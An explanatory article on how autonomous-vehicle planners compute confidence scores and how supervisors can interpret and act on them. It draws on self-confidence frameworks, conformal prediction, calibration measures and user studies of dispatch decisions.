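# Explaining an autonomous vehicle's confidence scores to its operators

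## What is a confidence score, and who has to act on it?

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck, drone, boat or submersible whose software handles the moment-to-moment driving. One part of that software, the planner, chooses the route, the manoeuvre or the trajectory. Some planners also compute a confidence score, an estimate of how well the chosen plan will meet a stated standard, such as arriving on time. The score goes to the operator or supervisor, the person who assigns the vehicle its tasks, monitors it and may step in. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control.

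Suppose a delivery van with nobody on board has to take a load to a clinic across town within 60 minutes. The planner has picked a route, and the supervisor's screen shows it with a confidence of 0.8. Rain is on the way, and she can either send the van or hold it and pay for a human courier.

The van is invented, but it closely resembles an example in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). In that example, an autonomous doughnut truck has to cross a road network without meeting a motorcycle gang, which would steal the doughnuts. A dispatch supervisor decides before the run whether it goes ahead, but has no control over the driving and no detailed knowledge of the software.

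### Confident about what?

At each step the doughnut truck can go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. Its planner contains a world model, a model of the truck and its surroundings that gives the probability of each possible next situation after each action. The designers add rewards. Reaching the destination uncaught earns 1,000 points, meeting the gang loses 1,000, and every time step on the road loses 100. The planner then searches for the way of choosing actions that earns the most points on average. A safe arrival after six steps on the road totals 400 points, while one after twelve steps totals minus 200.

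A planner of this kind returns the best plan it can find, which can still be a poor one. If every route to the clinic takes 70 minutes, the van's planner will return a 70-minute route, and the map on the supervisor's screen will look much as it does on a good day. The score is supposed to show this problem by comparing the plan's likely outcomes (commonly obtained by simulating the plan many times) with a standard set outside the planner, here the 60-minute deadline. If the deadline is cut to 45 minutes, the score should fall even though the route and the rain are the same. A score for punctuality doesn't measure whether the load will arrive intact unless someone includes that in the standard too.

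For the van, a score of 0.8 means an eight in ten chance of arriving within the hour. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) describes a different kind of score, which typically runs from −1 to +1. Its sign shows whether the likely outcomes lean below or above what the user will accept, so 0.8 on that scale does not mean an 80 per cent chance.

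The planner's confidence score is easy to confuse with the perception system's. The perception system identifies objects from camera and lidar data, and may label a shape "cyclist" with 95 per cent confidence. That score is about what is in front of the vehicle now, while the planner's is about how a course of action will turn out, so one can rise as the other falls. If a van identifies a cyclist with near certainty on a narrow road with no room to pass, its perception score will be high, but its planner's confidence in the arrival time may be low.

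People do confuse a vehicle's confidence in a detection with the reliability of its driving. In the experiment reported in *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), a vehicle showed pedestrians the words "Pedestrian Detected" with a percentage. Low percentages led participants to doubt the vehicle's decisions as well as its perception; one remarked that figures like 20 per cent "make me question the vehicle's actions". That inference is fairly reasonable, since a vehicle that perceives its surroundings poorly probably shouldn't be trusted to plan well. But an operator would be wrong to read a detection score as a forecast for the whole trip.

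The idea of having a vehicle report its own limits to its supervisor goes back to a 2015 conference paper by Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes, *Representing Autonomous Systems' Self-Confidence through Competency Boundaries*. A competency boundary is the edge of the conditions under which a system can do its job to the required standard. Israelsen and colleagues credit the paper with the term "machine self-confidence". According to *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), Hutchins and colleagues built a model of the system's confidence based on its sensing, optimisation, verification and action, and a display called the Trust Annunciator Panel to show the result to an operator.

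Experts set the confidence values by hand in advance. This lets designers account for weaknesses they may know about that no simulation will reveal, but it also requires them to anticipate combinations of conditions, such as rain, school traffic and a closed bridge on the same afternoon, before the van meets them. In most later work, the planner computes the score for the task at hand.

### Who is watching, and what can they see?

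How much a confidence score matters depends on how much is left for a person to do, and scales of autonomy rank vehicles by this. On one scale for unmanned ships, a vessel at the second-highest level decides, acts and reports its actions while an operator may watch, and a vessel at the highest level need not notify anybody. Most vehicles with a confidence score are below the highest level. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) describes them as supervised autonomous systems, in which software does some or all of the planning and sensing, and people connected by a communications link make decisions, interpret sensor data and diagnose problems. The level can also change during operation. In the experiment by Conlon and colleagues, participants could switch a simulated ground robot between autonomous and manual driving at any moment.

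The safety driver, who sits in the vehicle and can grab the wheel, has less time to act than any other operator. If the van had one, she would see the wet road, feel the brakes and have perhaps a second or two to act when something went wrong. Reading a number on the dashboard takes her attention off the road. A warning that the next ten minutes look difficult might help her get ready, but a paragraph explaining the warning probably wouldn't help while she is driving. Her presence also changes what everyone else has to do. The *Remote assistance investigation report* (2026) from the office of US Senator Ed Markey argues that a fully driverless vehicle needs far stricter remote safeguards than one with a human backup behind the wheel.

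A remote operator works from a control room, using video, maps and telemetry. How long she has to act depends on whether the vehicle can safely stop and wait for her. What she may do varies considerably by company and machine. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that remote staff at Waymo, the robotaxi company, advise the car but do not steer it, and that only a US-based team for crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle. Conlon and colleagues describe a ground-robot operator who can do more. The robot has a clear view of nearby craters and debris, but its data link is too narrow to send all of that back. The operator can let the robot drive itself or switch to a high-bandwidth link and drive it through the difficult stretch by remote control.

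One remote operator may also be responsible for many vehicles. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Cook and Smallman's *Human-centered command and control of future autonomous systems* describes an expected shift in military work from one operator per vehicle to one manager for several vehicles and missions. Nobody in that job can watch everything, so a confidence score can also show the operator where to look.

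The mission supervisor, like those in the clinic van and doughnut truck examples, approves plans before the vehicle leaves. She may have minutes or even hours, so she can read an explanation, ask for another route or ring the clinic. But she can't see the conditions the vehicle will meet, so she and the planner both have to work from a forecast. An underwater vehicle on a long dive is unlikely to have a good data link until it surfaces, so approval beforehand may be most of the supervision it gets. Drone delivery has a milder version of this problem. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* lists platforms beyond visual range and hard-to-read telemetry among the difficulties its supervisors will face.

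One person can do more than one of these jobs in an afternoon. The clinic's supervisor might approve the run at two o'clock, then hear at twenty past that the police have closed a bridge, which makes the 0.8 out of date. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* says of robots in general that what they can competently do may change during a mission, and that a supervisor who misjudges this may push them past their limits.

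The operator can use the score to approve the plan, reject it, or ask for a new one, perhaps with a later deadline or an instruction to avoid the hill. She can also approve the plan and watch more closely than usual, or take over if the vehicle allows it. One score for the whole trip is enough for approving or rejecting the plan. Watching more closely is much easier if she also has some idea where on the route the trouble lies, and to ask for a useful new plan, she needs some idea what the trouble is.

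### Trust, reliance and two ways to go wrong

Whether she acts on the score depends partly on trust. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, define trust as a psychological state in which someone willingly depends on another party, having considered traits such as its competence and integrity. Reliance is the behaviour: sending the van on the planner's route, or leaving the robot in automatic mode. Researchers can ask about trust in a questionnaire, but they can count reliance. Conlon and colleagues do it with a simple ratio,

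(robot's actions − person's actions) / (robot's actions + person's actions),

which is +1 if the robot did all the driving and −1 if the person did. Someone who let the robot take 30 steps out of 40 scores 0.5.

Israelsen and Ahmed's survey cites an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust without a matching change in their behaviour. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, by Williams, Yuh and Jain, starts from the established finding that people's decision to rely on automation depends on their confidence in their own ability to do the task, as well as on their trust in the automation. A safety driver who trusts the van may still take the wheel if she trusts her own driving more. Higher reported trust alone therefore doesn't show that people used the vehicle better.

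The standard terms for using automation badly come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who called over-reliance misuse and neglect or under-use disuse. For the clinic van, misuse is accepting a bad plan and disuse is rejecting a good one. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. When the automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

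A good plan can still turn out badly. Suppose an on-time delivery is worth 10 to the company, a late one is worth −40, and holding the van and calling the courier is worth −5. If the true chance of arriving on time is *p*, sending the van is worth 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) on average. That beats −5 whenever *p* is above 0.7, so at 0.8 the operator should send it, and about one such run in five will be late through no fault of hers. If the load is blood for surgery and a late delivery is worth −90, the threshold rises to 0.85, and she should hold the same van at the same score. Counting late arrivals would overstate misuse in the first case, and it would miss disuse altogether because a van that never left can't be late.

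Parasuraman and Riley trace much of the disuse of automation to false alarms, which designers make more likely when they ignore how rarely the problem occurs. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 runs would be late, and a low score flags 45 of them, along with 95 of the 950 that would be on time. Even though the score catches 90% of late runs, 95 of its 140 warnings are false. A supervisor who cancels every run with a low score will cancel about two good runs for each bad one, and a supervisor who notices this may stop looking at the score.

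### Why explain the score at all?

There is a respectable argument that the supervisor needs only a good score, without an explanation. Israelsen and Ahmed's survey, following the human-factors researcher Christopher Miller, treats the vehicle as a subordinate with a delegated task. People delegate to avoid dealing with the details, so the supervisor should care whether the vehicle can do the job as she intends, and much less about how it does it.

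The argument is weaker when the supervisor has information that the planner lacks. She has just heard about the bridge closure. If the planner has already allowed for it, she shouldn't lower the 0.8, because that would count the closure twice. If it hasn't, the 0.8 is for a trip that the van can no longer make. She can't tell which is true from the number alone, but she might be able to from an explanation that shows which conditions went into the score.

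That leaves three things to check, and success at one does not carry over to the others.

- Is the score right? Among many plans that score 0.8, about 80 in 100 should arrive within the hour. This match is calibration. It isn't enough by itself: in a fleet that is on time 80 per cent of the time, a planner could give every run 0.8 and be perfectly calibrated, and the supervisor would have no way to tell a good run from a bad one. Telling them apart is discrimination.
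- Is the explanation faithful? If the screen attributes the lost 0.2 mostly to rain, then rain has to be what lowered the number inside the planner. Whether rain really slows vans on that road is a separate matter, and belongs to the question about the score.
- Does the operator decide better? She should send fewer vans that ought to have stayed and hold fewer that ought to have gone, compared with what she would have done without the score or without its explanation.

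Israelsen and colleagues similarly separate a machine's perceived competency from its actual competency, and treat testing with human users as a separate task. Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, distinguish a model's explainability from the explanation people receive and from the interface that presents it, with the focus of evaluation shifting from the model towards the human across the three.

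An explanation can be faithful and useful even when the score is wrong. Suppose the bridge has closed, but the planner's map is a day old and the screen shows 0.8 with the note "bridge route open, light traffic". The note is faithful because the planner did calculate the score with the bridge open. The supervisor, who has heard about the closure, reads the note, sees the mistake and holds the van, which she might have sent if the screen had shown only the score.

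## How does a planner compute its confidence?

The most developed way of computing a confidence score starts from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task that involves a series of choices under uncertainty. The one used by the doughnut truck's planner consists of the truck's possible situations and actions, the probabilities in the planner's world model, and its rewards. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present situation and the action, not on anything that happened earlier. If the gang tends to give up after a long chase, the designers have to include the length of the chase in the situation, or the planner's probabilities won't reflect it.

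An algorithm called a solver searches this description for a good policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The best policy has the highest average value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. On a small road network a solver can work through every situation and action. On a large one that takes too long, so many planners use approximations such as Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures from the vehicle's present position and leaves most other situations unexamined.

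The planner therefore already has a number for how good its plan is, but Israelsen and colleagues give good reasons not to show it to the supervisor. The number is an average, so it hides the spread: a plan that always scores 100 points looks the same as one that scores 1,000 half the time and −800 the other half. The units are also arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves every decision unchanged, and designers often adjust the rewards until the vehicle behaves well, so a total of 400 may mean little to anyone else. Israelsen and colleagues therefore judge the finished plan against a separate standard.

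### Five factors

Their framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, splits the assessment into five factors.

- Alignment with the user's intent: whether the task in the software is the one the supervisor had in mind. A van with no instruction except to arrive by three may take a cobbled street with a load of glass vials.
- Model quality: whether the world model matches the world. If rain slows the traffic by 30 per cent and the model has it at 5, every forecast will be too cheerful.
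- Solver quality: whether the search for a plan was good enough for this task.
- Outcome assessment: whether the plan's likely results meet the standard. A perfect planner with a perfect model will still score low here if every road is jammed.
- Past experience: how this vehicle, or others like it, did on similar tasks.

Israelsen and colleagues have fully worked out only outcome assessment and solver quality. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* adds a first measure of model quality, the surprise index, which drops when the vehicle observes something improbable under its world model. There are suggestions for assessing intent and past experience, but no finished method. A score from this framework therefore mostly reflects how good the plan looks if the task description and the world model are right.

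The factors also depend on one another. In one simulation by Israelsen and colleagues, the solver stopped before it had found a good policy, and every run of the truck ended with a negative total. Outcome assessment gave −1, the lowest possible score, which was correct for that policy. But the truck did much better on the same roads with a finished policy. A supervisor who saw only the −1 might have blamed the roads, when the solver needed more computing time. Israelsen and colleagues therefore want at least outcome assessment and solver quality shown together. They mention taking the lowest of the five scores as one option for a single summary figure.

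### Weighing successes against failures

Chance events fall differently in each simulated run of a plan, so some runs may beat the supervisor's standard and others miss it. Outcome assessment averages the margins over all the runs, which gives two numbers:

U = the average margin of success, where a failed run counts as zero

L = the average margin of failure, where a successful run counts as zero

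Statisticians call U the upper partial moment and L the lower partial moment. Their ratio U/L can be anything from zero to infinity, which is awkward to display, so a last step turns it into a score between −1 and +1:

score = (U − L) / (U + L).

The published formula has an extra parameter that controls how sensitive the score is around the middle of the scale. When that parameter is 1, the formula reduces to the line above.

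Suppose the clinic van has two routes, and the planner simulates each of them ten times. On each route, the van arrives 10 minutes before the deadline in eight runs, so U is 8 minutes. In the other two runs, the van is 20 minutes late on Route A, which gives an L of 4 minutes, a ratio of 2 and a score of 0.33. On Route B it is only 5 minutes late in those runs, which gives an L of 1 minute, a ratio of 8 and a score of 0.78. The chance of arriving on time is 80 per cent on either route, but the scores differ because they also reflect how late the late runs are, so the score can't be the probability of arriving on time.

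Whether that helps depends on the load. If a late delivery is still useful to the clinic, but less useful with each minute of delay, the supervisor should prefer Route B, and the scores support that choice. If the load is worthless after 60 minutes, the two routes are equally good, and their scores differ for a reason that doesn't matter.

For all-or-nothing tasks, a simpler version counts successes and failures and ignores the margins. It uses the odds of success, here 0.8 to 0.2, or 4, and gives both routes a score of 0.6. An operator can turn that score back into a probability of success by adding 1 and halving the result. She can't do that with the margin version. If Route A's failed runs were 40 minutes late, U and L would both be 8 and the score would be 0, although the van would still be on time in eight runs out of ten. The margin version can also give a high score to a plan that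 is as likely to lose as to gain. In an example from Israelsen and colleagues, a plan with an even chance of gaining 25 points or losing 5 gets a score of two thirds.

The margin version loses information too. Any plan that never fails in simulation scores 1, whether it beats the deadline by one minute or by thirty. Israelsen and colleagues also point out that a moderate score can come from very different risks. A van that is a minute early in 99 runs out of 100 and 33 minutes late in the other scores 0.5, and so does a van that is 15 minutes early half the time and 5 minutes late the other half. A supervisor might accept the second van for a box of leaflets and refuse the first for almost any urgent delivery, but she can't tell them apart from the score alone.

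For the doughnut truck, Israelsen and colleagues set the standard at a total reward of zero, which the truck can reach only by arriving within ten steps without meeting the gang. In 10,000 simulated runs on a typical road network, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck got through. The confidence score was negative even though the solver had found the best possible policy, because the road network made the job hard. On a network with more escape routes, the score was much higher. Total reward was a crude standard, though, because a truck that spends a long time skilfully dodging the gang loses points at every step and gets a poor score.

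### Letting the supervisor choose the outcome

Generalized outcome assessment replaces the reward with any result the supervisor cares about, such as the battery charge left at the end or the number of sites visited. The designers sort the possible results into numbered bins, with higher numbers for better results, and the supervisor names the lowest bin she would accept, *z\**. If P(*z*) is the share of simulated runs that end in bin *z*, then

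U = the sum of (*z* − *z\** + 1) × P(*z*) over all bins from *z\** upwards

L = the sum of (*z\** − *z*) × P(*z*) over all bins below *z\**

and the score is again (U − L) / (U + L). Without the "+ 1", a run that landed exactly in the lowest acceptable bin would count for nothing, although it is a success. The choice of bins matters more than one might expect. With just two, "on time" and "late", both of the van's routes score 0.6, as in the odds version. With one bin for each minute, they separate again.

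*Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* tried this on a simulated fixed-wing drone that had one minute to fly past as many of six targets as possible. The researchers trained the drone's world model, a neural network, on 40,000 simulated flights with random control inputs. For the assessment, they simulated the mission 25 times in calm air and 25 times in a wind of about 7 metres per second. The drone finished with an average of 52 per cent of its battery left in calm air and 27 per cent in the wind.

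The paper translates scores into words for the operator. A score up to −0.5 is "very bad", and higher scores are "bad", "fair" (up to 0.2), "good" (up to 0.5) and "very good". The paper puts the boundary between "bad" and "fair" at −0.1 in one passage and −0.2 in another. The drone's confidence that it would finish with at least 40 per cent of the battery was "very good" in calm air and "very bad" in the wind. Its confidence that it would visit three or more targets was "very good" in calm air and "fair" in the wind. For four or more targets, it was "very bad" in both conditions.

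These labels are easy to misread. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* uses the same five on a scale from 0 to 1, but with boundaries at 0.25, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.75. A score of 0.5 is therefore "fair" for its ground robot and "good" for the drone. The drone paper explains "fair" as an even chance of success, which isn't generally true of a score that uses margins. For example, Route A with the 40-minute delays would be "fair" despite an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time.

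The number of simulations is a compromise between speed and accuracy. Simulating the drone's missions took about 47 seconds on a laptop, nearly as long as the mission itself, while the arithmetic afterwards took less than a thousandth of a second. A ground robot can stop and wait for a new score, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air. Yet 25 simulations give only a rough estimate. If a plan's true chance of success is 80 per cent, a batch of 25 will usually contain between 17 and 23 successes, giving an estimate between 68 and 92 per cent. Rare failures are easily missed altogether. A crash that happens once in 100 missions has a 78 per cent chance of not appearing in 25 simulations, and if nothing else goes wrong in them, the drone will report a confidence score of 1.

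### Could the planner have found a better plan?

A low outcome score doesn't show whether the task was hard or the search was poor. In *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) compare solver quality to an athlete's ability. A good player who is far behind near the end of a match will probably lose and knows it, but a weak player's forecast is unreliable because the player may be too naive to judge how the match is going.

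Ideally, the software would compare the planner's policy with the best one possible. But a planner that had the best policy wouldn't need an approximation in the first place. The comparison is therefore with a trusted solver, one that uses more time, memory or processing power than the vehicle can spare. Running it before every trip would defeat the purpose, so the designers run it in advance on a large set of sample tasks, and use the results to train a second model that predicts how well the trusted solver would do on a new task. For the doughnut truck the set contained 341 randomly generated road networks. Before a delivery, the truck's software simulates its own policy and compares the spread of total rewards with the spread that this second model predicts for the trusted solver:

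q = ± √(difference in average reward / full range of rewards) × H

H is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that don't overlap. The sign is positive if the vehicle's own solver earns more on average than the trusted one and negative if it earns less. (The 2025 paper reverses the subtraction that sets the sign, which would give worse solvers higher scores, but its worked examples follow the 2018 version given here.) Dividing by the full range keeps trivial differences from looking important. If one solver reliably earns 1 point and another reliably earns 2, their distributions don't overlap and H is nearly 1, but the difference is trivial on tasks where rewards run from −1,000 to 1,000. A final step maps q to a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means the vehicle's solver is as good as the trusted one.

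Israelsen and colleagues tested this by changing how many steps ahead the truck's solver looked. On a network of 13 junctions, solvers that looked six to ten steps ahead did about as well as the trusted solver, which looked nine ahead. On a network of 45 junctions, the trusted solver looked 25 steps ahead, and solvers that looked seven or ten ahead did far worse. A delivery van whose software plans well in a village could likewise fail in a city without any fault in the software. But looking further ahead didn't always help. On the larger network, a solver that looked one step ahead scored 0.83 and beat those that looked 4 to 19 ahead, possibly because they detected enough danger to make the truck loiter, which lost points.

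A score of 1 means only that the solver matches the trusted reference solver. If the reference solver performs poorly on some kind of road, a van with a score of 1 will perform just as poorly there.

### Planners that only rank their options

Many planners for road vehicles work over a much shorter horizon. They propose several trajectories for the next few seconds, score each one and drive the best. In learned planners, a neural network does some or all of this. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) describes several such planners (this Ahmed is Qadeer Ahmed, not the Nisar Ahmed of the self-confidence papers). CarPlanner learns its scores by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), then reorders the trajectories by explicit rules for safety and progress. PDM-Closed, which uses hand-written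 rules, simulates each trajectory and combines penalties for collisions with measures of progress, comfort and time to collision.

Scores like these are good enough for driving if the best trajectory gets the highest number. If three trajectories score 5, 3 and 2, adding 100 to each score or halving them all doesn't change which one the vehicle follows. Converting the scores into percentages that add up to 100 still only compares the trajectories with one another, not with any standard of safety. If all three pass too close to a cyclist, the least bad may still get 90 per cent, and a screen that showed this as "confidence: 90%" would mislead the operator.

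One way to get closer to real confidence is to generate several answers and measure how much they differ. A deep ensemble does this with several neural networks, each trained from different random starting values. Dropout, which needs less computation, runs one network repeatedly and switches off random parts of it each time. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares the two methods at forecasting where highway vehicles will go. With both, the region of likely positions widened as the forecast reached further ahead, and dropout gave the wider regions in the scene the paper illustrates. The paper covers traffic prediction rather than planning, but a planner needs such forecasts to judge its own trajectory.

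*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the plan itself. Its planner, EnDfuser, uses a diffusion model, a kind of neural network that turns random noise into a trajectory in small steps. EnDfuser produces a set of candidate trajectories for the same scene, so the spread among them is visible. A simple safety rule based on that spread raised the driving score by 1.7 per cent on a simulated benchmark. The gain is small, but it shows that the spread contains some usable information.

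Disagreement is still not the same as risk. In calm air, the simulated drone sometimes turned left to visit three targets and sometimes turned right to visit three others. The paths were very different, but the result was the same every time. Close agreement on a bad plan is more dangerous, and it can happen when networks trained on the same data share a blind spot.

### Correcting for past errors

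Conformal prediction adds a safety margin based on the size of the system's past errors. According to *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026), it works with any fixed prediction model and needs no assumptions about the model's internals or how the data are distributed. It needs a set of past cases with both the prediction and the true result.

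Chang and Ahmed use it to put a lower limit on the gap between a vehicle and other road users. They took 150 drives from nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving. For each drive, they compared the gap that the planner predicted for its chosen trajectory over four seconds with the gap that the recorded traffic would have left. They then sorted the 150 errors from the smallest overestimate to the largest and picked the 136th. (For a 90 per cent guarantee, the position is 0.9 × (150 + 1), rounded up.) That overestimate was 1.43 metres, and subtracting it from a new prediction gives a limit that should hold on at least 90 per cent of new drives. A predicted gap of 2 metres gives a limit of 0.57 metres, while a predicted gap of 1 metre gives a negative limit, so the trajectory gets no safety certificate.

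With a single forecast of the surrounding traffic, the limit held 93.3 per cent of the time on 150 further drives, and 68.7 per cent of the trajectories got a certificate. When Chang and Ahmed instead sampled many possible futures and averaged the gap over the worst tenth of them, the correction shrank from 1.43 metres to 0.03, and 87.3 per cent of trajectories got a certificate. The conformal step keeps the limit valid even when the forecast is poor, but the limit is then often too cautious to be useful.

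The guarantee is that no more than 10 per cent of all drives will get a certificate and then turn out to be unsafe. An operator could easily read too much into such a certificate, because if only 20 per cent of drives got one, half of the certificates could be false without breaking the guarantee. In the test, only three of about 131 certificates were false.

The method also assumes that future drives resemble past ones. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately, the correction for the single forecast was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh and 2.70 metres in Singapore, so a van that moved between them could have a margin that was far too small or far too large. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) notes that when a vehicle takes its own uncertainty into account, it drives differently and other road users react, so the old record no longer matches the traffic the vehicle meets. The paper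 proposes alternating between driving and recalibrating until the margins settle. Chang and Ahmed claim no guarantee for a vehicle that keeps replanning as it drives, as vehicles do in practice.

The operator may never see this correction as a score, because *Conformal Constraint Tightening* builds it into the planner's safety limits, so that the vehicle leaves extra room from the start. Four seconds of clearance is also a much shorter-term outcome than a delivery within the hour. For whole tasks, Israelsen and colleagues point to a conformal method by Guyer and Dietterich, which gives a calibrated probability that the total reward will fall in a range the user chooses.

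### Checking the score against results

However a planner computes its confidence score, an analyst has to compare the scores with the outcomes of its runs. To measure calibration error, the analyst groups runs with similar scores, finds the gap in each group between the average score and the share of runs that succeeded, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run had a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. This measure averages 0.5 if the scores are random and equals 1 if every successful run scored higher than every failed one.

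Suppose a company records 100 van trips. Its planner scored 50 of them at 0.9, and 40 of those arrived on time. It scored the other 50 at 0.7, and 30 of those arrived on time. The table compares this planner with a corrected version that subtracts 0.1 from every score, and with a planner that scores every trip at 0.7.

| Planner | Scores it gives | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
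|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 or 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Corrected | 0.8 or 0.6 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Constant | always 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Subtracting 0.1 removes the calibration error completely and does nothing for discrimination, because the trips stay in the same order.

The Brier score, which Israelsen and colleagues recommend for checking outcome assessments, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. The score combines calibration and discrimination in one figure, and here the overconfident original planner ties at 0.21 with the constant one, whose scores don't distinguish good trips from bad. An operator would be better off with the original, since she could learn to adjust its scores down slightly. A good Brier score also doesn't mean good driving. If the gang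 nearly always catches a doughnut truck and the truck's planner predicts this, the planner will have an excellent score.

These tests suit scores that are probabilities or convert into them, like the odds version of outcome assessment, but not the margin version. Adding 1 to the margin score and halving the result gives 0.67 for Route A and 0.89 for Route B, though the true chance is 0.8 for both. A Brier test would penalize the margin score for including lateness, which its designers intended it to include. A fairer test would recompute U and L from real trips and compare them with the simulated values.

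Any of these checks needs a lot of trips. For example, to estimate the success rate of plans that score 0.8 to within five percentage points, a company needs about 250 completed trips with that score. The company can also learn only from the vans it sends, so if supervisors hold most of the vans with low scores, it will have very little evidence about whether those scores were right.

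## Do operators decide better when they see the score alone?

A confidence score can improve a decision only by changing it. At the first set of prices given earlier for the clinic van, the supervisor should send the van whenever its chance of arriving on time is above 70 per cent. If she already planned to send it, a score of 0.75 or 0.95 doesn't change her decision. A score of 0.6 is useful because it falls below the break-even point, which means she should not send the van.

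One experiment with the doughnut truck had a break-even point built into its rules. McGinley and Ahmed, in *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making*, give the scoring. A participant who dispatched the truck gained 1 point if it got through and lost 1 if the bandit caught it. A participant who declined lost 0.25. If *p* is the truck's chance of getting through, dispatching it is worth

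*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

points on average, which beats −0.25 whenever *p* is above 0.375. For any choice with one value for success, one for failure and one for declining,

break-even chance = (declining − failure) / (success − failure),

and here that is 0.75 / 2.

I suspect most people would put the line at 50 per cent.

A truck with a 40 per cent chance of arriving is more likely to get caught. But dispatching it loses 0.2 points on average, which is less than the 0.25 lost by declining.

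Suppose half of all trucks get through, and a participant makes 30 decisions. The table shows the best she can do with no score and with each of three perfectly calibrated scores. Each score has two possible values, with the higher given to half the runs and the lower to the other half.

| Scores she sees | Best policy | Average points over 30 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Dispatch every truck | 0 |
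| 0.6 or 0.4 | Dispatch every truck | 0 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | Dispatch only at 0.8 | 5.25 |
| 1 or 0 | Dispatch only at 1 | 11.25 |

The scores of 0.6 and 0.4 separate better runs from worse ones, but they don't help her decide because both are above 0.375, the cutoff for accepting a run. If she assumes the cutoff is 0.5, she will decline the 0.4 runs and average −0.75 points, when she could have averaged 0 by ignoring the score.

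The scale can mislead an operator in the same way. On the odds version of outcome assessment, a 37.5 per cent chance scores −0.25. An operator who holds trucks because their scores are negative will hold some that should go.

### The dispatch study

Brett Israelsen ran the experiment for a 2019 doctoral thesis, with 255 paid participants from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw maps of road networks and decided whether to send the truck on each one. Some saw a report of the planner's outcome assessment, some a report of its solver quality, some both and some neither. The reports were grades on a short scale, so participants had to work out for themselves which grades justified sending the truck. Each person made 30 decisions according to McGinley and Ahmed, or 40 according to Israelsen and Ahmed.

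Israelsen expected the reports to raise participants' scores, increase their trust and speed up their decisions. The reports had a strong effect on scores, a weaker effect on trust and almost none on decision time, so they didn't save participants any work or noticeably slow them down.

Neither account gives the improvement in points, and a total would not show which mistakes the participants stopped making. Declining to send a truck that would have been captured saves 0.75 points, while sending a truck that gets through, when it would otherwise have been held back, gains 1.25. An improvement of 3.75 points could therefore mean five fewer captures (less misuse) or three more deliveries (less disuse), and a company might care a good deal about which it was.

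Solver quality helped, which is a little surprising because it doesn't forecast the delivery. Perhaps the networks that were hard for the solver also tended to be hard for the truck.

Participants could only choose go or no go. McGinley and Ahmed explain that this kept other influences on trust out of the experiment and made the task easy for non-experts to understand. This limit also left out much of what a real supervisor does, such as asking for another route or a later deadline.

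### Sharing the driving with a robot

Conlon and colleagues asked each of 155 online participants to get a simulated robot across a grid roughly 30 squares long and 8 deep. Participants could switch between driving the robot and letting it drive itself. Obstacles blocked the way, debris knocked the robot onto a random neighbouring square if it was driving itself, and a crater ended the task. The map showed only the robot, the goal, the squares near the robot and any ground it had already explored.

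Before each task, the robot's software simulated the trip 100 times and turned the results into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". The label appeared above the map in a report such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". For some participants, the software instead picked the label at random. Some participants also had a robot that made random moves half the time. Nobody told participants which kind of report or robot they had. Every participant also did some tasks with no report, for comparison.

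Fewer tasks ended with the robot in a crater when participants had reports from the simulations than when they had no report. The paper calls the effect moderate and gives a Cramér's V of 0.22 (0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one), but the published test statistic gives about 0.15. Participants also aborted more tasks when they had a report, so some of the avoided failures may have been aborted missions rather than successes. That is still an improvement if the robot is expensive.

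The comparison may have put the reports at a disadvantage. According to the paper's description, the simulations used the robot's normal driving policy. If that was also true for the erratic robots, their "informed" reports described a better driver than the one participants had.

Participants who received simulation-based reports rated the robot slightly higher for capability and reliability, but neither difference was statistically significant. Good driving by the robot raised both ratings by at least one standard deviation. In both this experiment and the dispatch study, the reports had a clearer effect on what people did than on how much they said they trusted the machine.

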